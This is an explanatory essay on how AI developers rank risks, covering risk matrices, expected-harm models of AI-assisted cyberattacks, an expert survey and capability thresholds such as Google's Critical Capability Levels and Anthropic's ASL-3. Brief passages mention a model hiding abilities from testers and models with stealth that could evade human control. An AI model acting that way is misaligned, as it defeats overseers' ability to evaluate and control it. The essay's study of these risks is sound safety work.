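In an invented example, risk A has a 9 percent chance of causing $9 billion of damage, and risk B has an 11 percent chance of causing $1.1 billion. The matrix separates two likelihood bands at 10 percent, and one of its severity bands runs from $1 billion to $10 billion. Both risks fall into that severity band, but B falls into the higher likelihood band, so B ranks above A. However, B's expected damage is $121 million, less than a sixth of A's $810 million.

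The matrix exaggerated the difference between 9 percent and 11 percent and hid the difference between $9 billion and $1.1 billion. Narrower bands would reduce both errors but not remove them, since every band has edges. Cox found that a typical matrix might correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Risk matrices give the worst results when the more likely risks are also the less severe ones. For example, a matrix might have two bands for probability, divided at 50 percent, and two for damage, divided at $5 billion. It rates a risk low if both values are in the lower band, medium if one is in the higher band, and high if both are.

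| Invented risk | Chance | Damage | Rating | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 65% | $1 billion | Medium | $650 million |
| D | 35% | $4 billion | Low | $1.4 billion |
| E | 5% | $7 billion | Medium | $350 million |

D has by far the largest expected damage but the lowest rating. The matrix gives C and E the same rating, and both times it ranks one risk above another, it is wrong. A coin toss would get about half of these comparisons right. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common, because many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. An AI developer's list of risks could easily follow this pattern if it includes both everyday fraud and catastrophic attacks.

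Matrices also have no rule for adding risks together. Ten separate routes to an epidemic might each get a low rating, even though together they make an epidemic quite likely. A developer can still use a matrix to start a discussion or to separate trivial risks from extreme ones. To rank risks that are closer together, it should keep the estimates behind each rating and compare those directly, even if they are rough.

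### How developers of AI agents rank risks

These methods describe how people ought to rank risks. To learn how developers rank them in practice, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers came from different product teams, and all built AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

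Before the interview, each developer chose the three principles that most concerned them for their agent from a list of eight that included privacy, fairness and accountability. They then rated how relevant the risks under those principles were. The researchers randomly picked five of the relevant risks, and the developer ranked them by importance for that agent and explained the order.

Most of the developers' explanations were about the product. Fourteen developers mentioned how well the agent did its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after launch, 11 regulation, and 9 clients' concerns or business goals. One developer gave low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

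The developers showed this preference before the ranking began, when only three of the 35 chose human, social and environmental wellbeing as one of their principles. Job losses came under that principle, so the other 32 could not have had them among the five risks to rank. Lee and colleagues suggest that the available ways of identifying risks centred on whether a product was useful, whether people adopted it and how the company deployed it. They do not conclude that the developers were unaware of harms such as job losses.

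Developers also considered how ready they were to mitigate each risk. They gave a risk lower priority if they trusted the model and tools involved or if the remedy looked straightforward, and higher priority if the remedy was not yet well understood. For example, one developer gave leaks of proprietary data high priority partly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

The researchers had asked about importance rather than the order of work, so this may seem backwards to a manager who wants to start with quick repairs. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards added engineering costs, and 15 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. A developer could therefore rank a risk as most important and it could still go unfixed for a long time.

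The study is only weak evidence about frontier laboratories. It covers one company, relies on developers' accounts of their own work, and includes only people who had already tried to address risks in their products. Its list of risks included agents that deceive or act against human values, but not weapons or mass-casualty attacks. Frontier developers have staff who work specifically on catastrophic risks, and their frameworks require them to test for some of these regardless of what a product team prefers.

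Frontier laboratories face some of the same pressures, including release dates and safeguards that make a product less useful. The preference for risks close to the product would probably be strongest where a framework lets staff choose, such as when they decide which unlisted dangers to investigate. Interviews with the people who make those choices could test this.

### Routes that nobody has imagined

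The main weakness of threat modelling is that analysts can rank only the routes to harm they have thought of. After a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a small part of what could happen. Analysts also have no objective way to tell when a set of scenarios is large enough. The problem is especially serious for loss of control, which has no precedent.

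People tend to underestimate the causes a diagram leaves out, even when it has a branch for them. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, studied what happens when a researcher removes branches from a fault tree. People should move all of the missing causes' probability to the branch for "all other" causes, but they move only part of it. If the fraud example left out the hijacked supplier account, readers would probably give too little weight to "other tricks". A neat diagram can therefore make a team too confident that it has covered everything.

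An incomplete set of scenarios can still be useful for choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard higher. That agreement is a good reason to trust the ranking, but a much weaker one if both models leave out the same route to harm.

Supporters of threat modelling can reply that open-ended testing will find the routes to harm that threat models miss. Campos and colleagues recommend giving expert red-teamers inside and outside the company enough time and access for this work. If the testers find something serious, analysts review it in stages and build a threat model for it. The EU's code also says model evaluations should include open-ended testing. In late 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's policy had no specific pre-release step for finding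 new kinds of risk, although the company's red-teaming and its rewards for reporting flaws could help. Meta planned workshops with experts to look for new scenarios.

This reply is partly convincing. Open-ended testing is good at finding unexpected abilities, such as using long documents to supply knowledge a model lacks. It is less suited to harms that depend on things outside the test, including who wants to cause damage, how well the targets defend themselves, and what happens when millions of people use a model for months. A capable model might also hide an ability from its testers. So testing can add routes to the list, but finding nothing new doesn't show that the list is complete.

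Developers can combine this approach with others. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for systematically going through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect, and considering how both competence and incompetence could cause harm in each case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' threat modelling among other things, recommends that companies also publish the threat models they decided not to prioritise. Outside experts could then see what a company had considered and point out what it had missed.

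Safeguards on shared steps offer some protection even against routes nobody has described. A bank that checks unusual payments may stop a new kind of scam if it ends in a bank payment, but not one that has the victim pay with gift cards.

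## Weighting risks by expected harm

After mapping the routes to harm, a developer still has to estimate how much harm to expect from each. To compare a common scam with a rare attack on a power grid, analysts need a figure for each, and the usual choice is expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each type of misuse by multiplying three numbers:

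Expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. The harm that AI adds is the total harm across all routes with AI, minus the total without it.

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack five companies a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of damage. Now suppose AI draws in another 100 groups, lets every group attack six companies, and raises the success rate to 3 percent. The total rises to 1,800 attempts, 54 successes and $54 million of damage, so AI has added $34 million. None of the three factors increases by more than half, but together the increases multiply the damage by 2.7.

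Splitting the estimate also clarifies what a safeguard would do. Closing criminals' accounts reduces the number of attempts, fixing software flaws lowers the chance of success, and keeping backups limits the harm from successful attacks.

Anterola and colleagues also account for how a developer releases a model. They multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers. The factor is lower if only approved customers have access, and it can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

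### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI made one of the first attempts to estimate these numbers for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and estimated the yearly damage from each in dollars.

The researchers started by combining types of attacker, target and method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, reports 560 possible combinations. The researchers kept a few that were realistic and likely to become worse with AI, most of which had been common in the past. These range from an amateur tricking a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account to a state's best hacking unit stealing missile designs. In between, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies and encrypts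 its files, and demands a ransom of around $100,000.

Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage per success. The first two multiply to give the number of attempts. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between its computers. They then multiplied the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker had completed the one before.

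The researchers then estimated all four factors for a world in which attackers got no useful help from AI. They used past cases and figures from police, government agencies and security companies, and a specialist reviewed each model. To check this review, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they gave to one specialist, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one specialist.

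The hardest part was estimating AI's effect, because nobody has good data on how many extra attacks it causes. The researchers instead used models' scores on two sets of hacking tests. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each of several test tasks, the researchers asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The experts then estimated quantities such as how many criminals would attack with that model's help and how often they would succeed.

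The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every estimate, each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The small-company ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers did not repeat this process for the other eight models. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, answer as five invented experts.

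Finally, they combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The average of the results gives the expected yearly damage, and their spread shows how uncertain the experts were.

### What the cyberattack models found

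The best AI models of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage was much higher still for a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both sets of tests. The largest increase from the 2025 models was in invoice fraud by an amateur, where AI can research the victims and write them personal emails. No single one of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios, so a developer who looked only at success rates would miss much of the added harm.

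Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to how the simulated experts gave their ranges. These were often narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average even where the experts expected AI to make little difference. For example, if 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $200 million, the average is almost $3 million, but an estimator who gives a narrow range around the typical attack will put it at about $1 million.

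In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimated increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios, which only the simulated experts assessed, may therefore be too low. The human answers also had problems. For example, one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large.

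Some of the researchers' assumptions push the estimates up instead. They assumed that criminals could get around a model's safeguards completely, and they did not account for improvements in defences. Their method could not estimate the risk from an entirely new kind of attack, because it multiplies a baseline that is zero for such an attack.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help set priorities. This is reasonable when scenarios differ enormously, but when the gap is small, an error as large as the difference between human and simulated experts' estimates could easily reverse the order.

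The estimates for the models of October 2025 are also dated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models' hacking abilities have increased since then and that some developers' tests no longer rule out a high level of risk. The estimates for the hypothetical stronger model are probably a better guide to the present.

### Harms with less data

Cybercrime suits this method unusually well because it happens all the time, but even its total cost is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start by estimating that it costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI increased cybercrime by 1 percent, the added harm would be $5 billion using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI total. Anterola and colleagues prefer the worldwide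 estimate because many victims never report a crime, but they describe it as correct only to an order of magnitude. They chose many of the other values in their cyber model themselves, as illustrations.

When they applied the same formula to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number, though the exercise helped identify what evidence was missing. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress instead of estimating expected harm, because faster research could worsen many different dangers without leading to one particular harm.

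*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* is meant to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but it does not claim to work for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the job market. A developer that ranked only the risks it could model this way would leave those harms out.

### A survey of 272 experts

Another approach is to ask specialists about every risk directly, as Saeri and colleagues did in a Delphi study published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The 272 experts worked in 37 countries, mostly at universities and other research organisations. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

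The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by late 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, privacy and the environment. Its levels for physical and financial harm were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
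|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept this description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

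These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
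| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" are races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Average severity fell for every risk in the mitigation scenario, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 percent. Power centralisation was at 11 percent, as was inequality and unemployment. Among the top five risks whose new figures Saeri and colleagues highlight, competitive dynamics had the largest proportional fall, from about 17 percent to 7 percent.

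That large fall might mean that the experts consider races between developers fairly easy to restrain, or it might reflect the high initial rating, which left more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also did not ask how well particular safeguards would work, which a developer needs to know to compare how much harm each one prevents for its cost.

### What the survey can settle

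The survey cannot establish the order of the top five, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and their intervals overlap. The intervals also understate the real uncertainty, because they show only how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts. If most experts in the field share the same mistake, a larger sample will not correct it.

A risk with a higher severity score can have a lower expected harm. Suppose one hypothetical risk is certain to cause 50 deaths, which is level 3, so it scores 3. Another has a 20 percent chance of killing two million people, which is level 5, and otherwise does negligible harm. The second risk scores only 1.8, although its expected harm is 400,000 deaths. The levels are evenly spaced on the scale, but the number of deaths can rise more than ten-thousandfold between levels. The experts' probabilities are therefore more useful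 than their average scores for ranking catastrophic risks.

Even those probabilities are hard to combine. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both the dangerous capabilities category and the weapons and cyberattacks category, so adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice. Saeri and colleagues also did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 18 risks leads to catastrophe. If each risk had a 10 percent chance and all were independent, that chance would be 85 percent. If the risks were all likely to happen together, it could be close to the highest probability for any single risk, about 21 percent.

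Some of the probabilities may reflect financial losses rather than deaths, and such losses could reach the catastrophic level fairly easily. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test because some harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. But if cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion. An expert who expects this and an expert who expects a pandemic could both report a high chance of catastrophe, though a developer would respond to the two risks very differently.

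Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 10 percent predictions come true about one time in ten, and nobody has tested these experts this way. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, partly because they used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

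The results are still useful for deciding which risks deserve a closer look, because many specialists considered each risk, explained their reasons and had two chances to change their minds. Three of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation) are missing from the main lists in developers' frameworks. A developer that leaves them out should have a better reason than assuming experts consider them minor, though the survey doesn't prove that they belong on those lists.

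### When a tiny probability decides the order

Very rare disasters are hard to rank by expected harm because their probabilities are so uncertain, and better surveys would not solve this. Suppose risk X has a 50 percent chance each year of killing 100 people, so its expected harm is 50 deaths a year. Risk Y would kill a million people, but analysts can say only that its yearly chance is between 0.001 percent and 0.1 percent. Its expected harm is therefore between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year, which is anywhere from a fifth of X's to 20 times as much.

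The order changes when Y's probability is 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. History can't show whether Y's probability is above or below that. If it were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of going 50 years without a disaster would be 95 percent. If it were 0.001 percent a year, the chance would be 99.95 percent. Because these chances are almost the same, 50 years without a disaster is very weak evidence for either probability.

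Choosing a middle value doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 0.05 percent, which gives 505 expected deaths. The geometric mean is 0.01 percent, ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one, which gives 100 expected deaths. Y ranks above X either way, but a developer might give Y very different amounts of attention depending on which value they use.

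Analysts could instead consider how likely the high figure is to be correct. If the two ends of the range were the only possibilities, Y would rank higher once they gave the high end a probability of just over 4 percent. This is a strong reason not to assume that an uncertain risk is small. When the possible harm is enormous, even a modest chance that the risk is at the high end can account for most of the expected harm.

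Weighting risks by expected harm can also push almost any imagined disaster to the top of the list. A risk that would kill a billion people outranks one expected to kill 50 people a year if its yearly probability is more than one in 20 million. Nobody can reliably tell that probability from one a hundred times smaller. A developer who followed expected harm strictly could therefore give most of its attention to whichever imagined disaster had the highest death toll.

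Expected harm also hides a difference that many people care about. Fifty deaths a year and a one-in-20,000 yearly chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, but a society could recover from the first much more easily. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. The chance of losing more than 10,000 people in a year is zero for the first risk and one in 20,000 for the second. A developer who uses this approach still has to decide what to do about a probability it can't measure.

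### The case for rough numbers

Supporters of rough numerical estimates point out that a company has to set priorities whether or not it writes estimates down. If it spends far more on guarding against biological weapons than against fraud, it has already made a judgement about their relative importance.

Mistakes are also easier to find in numerical estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply damages by ten. If yearly damages barely change, analysts know the forecast was wrong. A forecast that damages will increase "significantly" is much harder to disprove. When two experts reach different totals, they can compare each factor and discover, for instance, that they agree about everything except the number of attackers.

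A probability estimate can be useful even if it isn't a measured frequency. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that people update as evidence arrives. If an experiment showed that beginners with AI help still failed at a crucial laboratory step, analysts could lower their estimate of the probability of an attack that depends on that step. They could also see in advance which experiments were most likely to change the ranking of risks.

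### The case for refusing them

Critics can reply that updating works only if people start from a sensible estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Each estimate reflects one person's views on matters such as how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. Jackson and colleagues add that experts disagree about the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Using a wide range for each number doesn't correct an error in the scenario.

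Touzet and colleagues warn that experts' estimates may also give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger. Existing estimates can influence later reviewers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists who checked their finished models may have stayed too close to the figures already in them.

A company that wanted to release a model quickly could exploit this uncertainty by choosing the low end of the range for Y, calculating 10 expected deaths, and presenting its decision to work on X first as a scientific result. Saying plainly that nobody knows Y's probability would be more honest and would make the danger harder to dismiss.

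The objections are convincing against single figures for unprecedented disasters, but much weaker against ranges. A company that refused to use any numbers could still ignore Y, and its reasoning would be harder to check. For frequent harms such as fraud, rough estimates are good enough to separate large problems from small ones, and they can be corrected using yearly losses.

For rare disasters, a developer should calculate the ranking at both ends of the range. If the order stays the same, the uncertainty doesn't affect that choice. If it changes, as it does for X and Y, the developer should treat the order as unknown and provide some protection against Y while it looks for better evidence. It could also publish the range and the one-in-20,000 point at which the order changes, so outside experts know which figure to challenge.

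## Using capability thresholds to decide when to act

Most developers decide when a model needs stronger protection by using an if-then rule, and seldom by using estimates of rare disasters. If the model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before going further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists these capability thresholds first among the features that twelve developers' policies share.

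With this rule, a developer has to test whether its model could help someone release a pathogen, but doesn't have to estimate how many people want to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares capability thresholds with three alternatives. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power spent on training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold is a level of danger itself, which nobody can estimate reliably. An outcome-based threshold describes a scenario, such as a beginner making a biological weapon, and evaluators judge how much the model would contribute, but realistic scenarios are hard to write. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because they are a better guide to danger than computing power and are easier to measure than risk.

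### Risks in order of arrival

Under the if-then rule, developers address risks in the order in which models reach them, which may not match the size of the risks. For example, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's tests, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later set off one for CBRN weapons. Even the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored far below the warning level for automated AI research.

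Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends its strictest protection against theft for a model that can fully automate AI research. Google argues that whoever controlled such a model could quickly reach abilities "much more powerful" than those behind its other thresholds, with potentially catastrophic results. That danger is still the furthest away. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

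Addressing risks in the order that models reach the thresholds keeps a company from using scarce staff time on abilities that no model has. It works badly for safeguards that take a long time to build. If security against a hostile state takes two years to install and the warning comes six months before a model reaches the threshold, the company starts 18 months too late. When a model reaches two thresholds at once, the rule requires both sets of safeguards but doesn't rank them, so the company still has to decide how to divide its engineers between them.

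### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in late September, as Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. There are five:

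| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
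| AI research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google added level 2+ to protect against disloyal staff and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

A lower security level doesn't necessarily mean that Google expects less harm. Google recommends level 2+ for CBRN partly because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. States might well want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects defenders to use AI too. For manipulation, it argues that the harm would build up more slowly and that society could resist it. thezvi's objection to OpenAI's policy, that a very persuasive model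 could weaken the will to resist, could also be made to that last assumption.

Google tests its models for manipulation before release, which OpenAI stopped doing in 2025. Google considers harms such as financial loss, physical injury or damage to democracy, but not the objection that manipulation wrongs people even when it causes no further harm. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that the model did not reach the warning level. The comparison with earlier models is not very reassuring, because Google defines the threshold relative to a world without generative AI. A series of models could approach that threshold in small steps, with none significantly more manipulative than the one before.

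Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers models that give weaker CBRN help. The other covers models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them evade human control, an area where Google previously had only an exploratory approach.

When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google prepares a safety case, and an internal body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable before any general release. The rule is much less definite about the response than about the trigger. Google may wait until a model reaches the level to choose specific safeguards, and it doesn't define "severe" or "acceptable" numerically. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praised the tracked levels and the stronger security, but called the governance section thin and noted that much still depends on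 the company's judgement.

This flexibility lets Google respond in ways that a fixed list might not include, such as limiting who can use a model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being in September 2026. But outsiders can't check whether a company kept its promise if it promised only to decide later how to respond.

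### How early the alarm must sound

A company that notices a dangerous ability only after a model has it may have no time to respond. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly before each Critical Capability Level. The gap is a safety buffer that has to cover however much models improve before the next test.

Suppose a dangerous ability corresponds to 100 points on some scale, models' scores double every three months, and the company tests every six months. Scores can double twice between tests, which is fourfold growth, so the alarm has to sit at 25 points. A model that scores 24 sets off no alarm, and by the next test its successor may score 96. In general:

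Alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time the buffer has to cover and d is the time the ability takes to double. If scores began doubling every two months, they could grow eightfold in six months, and the alarm would have to drop to 12.5.

Even then, the company might learn of the danger just as it arrived. To leave three months for building safeguards, the buffer has to cover nine months. The company would then have to set the alarm at 12.5 again with the original three-month doubling time, or below 5 with the two-month doubling time. It could also test more often. With the three-month doubling time, if it tested every three months and needed no extra time for safeguards, it could set the alarm at 50.

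Google says it may test more often or move its alarms if progress makes the buffer too small. It also gives models extra tools and computing power during tests, because other people may work harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. AI research is an exception because Google doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into it than Google does. For AI research, Google can also use records of how much its models have sped up its own work.

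Real test scores are rarely as neat as the points in this example. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests and none of the 13 in a newer set. The old set leaves almost no room to measure improvement, and the new set can't register any until a model solves a whole challenge. Nobody could tell from these results alone whether the model had half of the dangerous ability or a tenth of it. Evaluators therefore have good reason to use several tests of graded difficulty along with expert judgement.

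A company can also change what sets off its own alarm. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google's CBRN alarm in 2025, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 3 Pro then did significantly better on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but it did not set off the alarm because Google had revised its framework in between. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, and it kept the safeguards as a precaution. The revision may well have improved the test, but a company with a model to sell has an interest in making alarms harder to set off, so it should publish results under both the old and the new definitions.

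### Where to draw the line for biological weapons

By May 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum had settled on slight variations of one threshold for biological weapons: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The wording still leaves room for different results:

| Developer | Who receives the help | What the help is compared with |
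|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a specialist | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic (2025) | Someone with basic science training, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 |
| Google (2026) | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

A baseline from a fixed year keeps the standard from shifting. If each new model were compared only with the tools available at its release, abilities could grow for years while each increase looked small. But a fixed baseline can go out of date, for example if a public database later makes the same information easy to find. The Frontier Model Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question and hasn't defined how much help is "significant".

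Evaluators check whether a model can help a beginner past the usual bottlenecks, such as getting materials and equipment, solving problems with a laboratory protocol, and releasing the weapon. No single test is decisive, and someone with the right information would still need a laboratory. The Forum therefore treats a crossed threshold mainly as a signal for closer study or more safeguards, not as proof that an attack has become likely.

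A model can also stay below a threshold for beginners while speeding up the work of a biologist who already knows how to cause harm. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had additional thresholds in 2025, several of which covered help for experts, but the beginner threshold was the only one the whole industry agreed on.

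### Proving danger or failing to show safety

Test results are often ambiguous when a model is near a threshold, so the company needs a rule for when to add safeguards. It can add them only when it has shown that the model is dangerous, or whenever it can't show that the model is safe.

Anthropic took the second approach on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which make a model harder to steal and harder to use for catastrophic harm. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic science training with CBRN weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but could not rule it out. On the same day, the company released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

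Anthropic could apply level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 quickly because it had started preparing them early. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explains that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but that it prepared them because later models might. Without that preparation, it would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with weaker protection.

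A simple calculation supports adding safeguards before a developer is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million, and a model above the threshold would cause $10 billion of expected damage without them and none with them. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance that the model is above the threshold is greater than 1 percent. A company that waited until it was 95 percent sure could accept billions of dollars of expected damage to avoid spending $100 million. If the safeguards stopped only half the damage, the break-even point would rise to 2 percent, still far below 95 percent.

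Acting before it is clear whether a model has reached a threshold can cause confusion. Anthropic called its decision to treat a model as level 3 "precautionary and provisional", and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how such a model differed from one that had reached level 3. The difference matters if a company has made other promises that apply once a model reaches the threshold.

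A larger difficulty is that, as models become more capable, evaluators may soon be unable to show that any new model is below the threshold. The threshold would then no longer distinguish between models, and the company would need another way to decide how much protection is enough. Anthropic has since moved away from fixed thresholds.

### Working back from an acceptable level of risk

A capability threshold is useful only if it is set at the right level, and testing a model can't show what that level is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should first set a limit on the harm they will accept, then use that limit to help choose their capability thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models, because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

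Suppose a developer decides that its model may add no more than 10 expected deaths a year from one kind of attack. Analysts estimate that 20 groups will each try once a year and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, because 20 × 0.0005 × 1,000 is 10. The analysts then study which kinds of help would raise the chance that much. They might conclude that a model would have to correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes at least half the time. That becomes the capability threshold, and evaluators can test whether the model reaches it.

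The calculation also shows when the threshold should change. If the number of groups rose to 40, the permitted increase would fall to 0.025 percentage points, and an unchanged model that was acceptable last year might need new safeguards. A company that had written down only the threshold, "corrects half of a beginner's mistakes", without the calculation behind it would have no reason to notice that the threshold was out of date.

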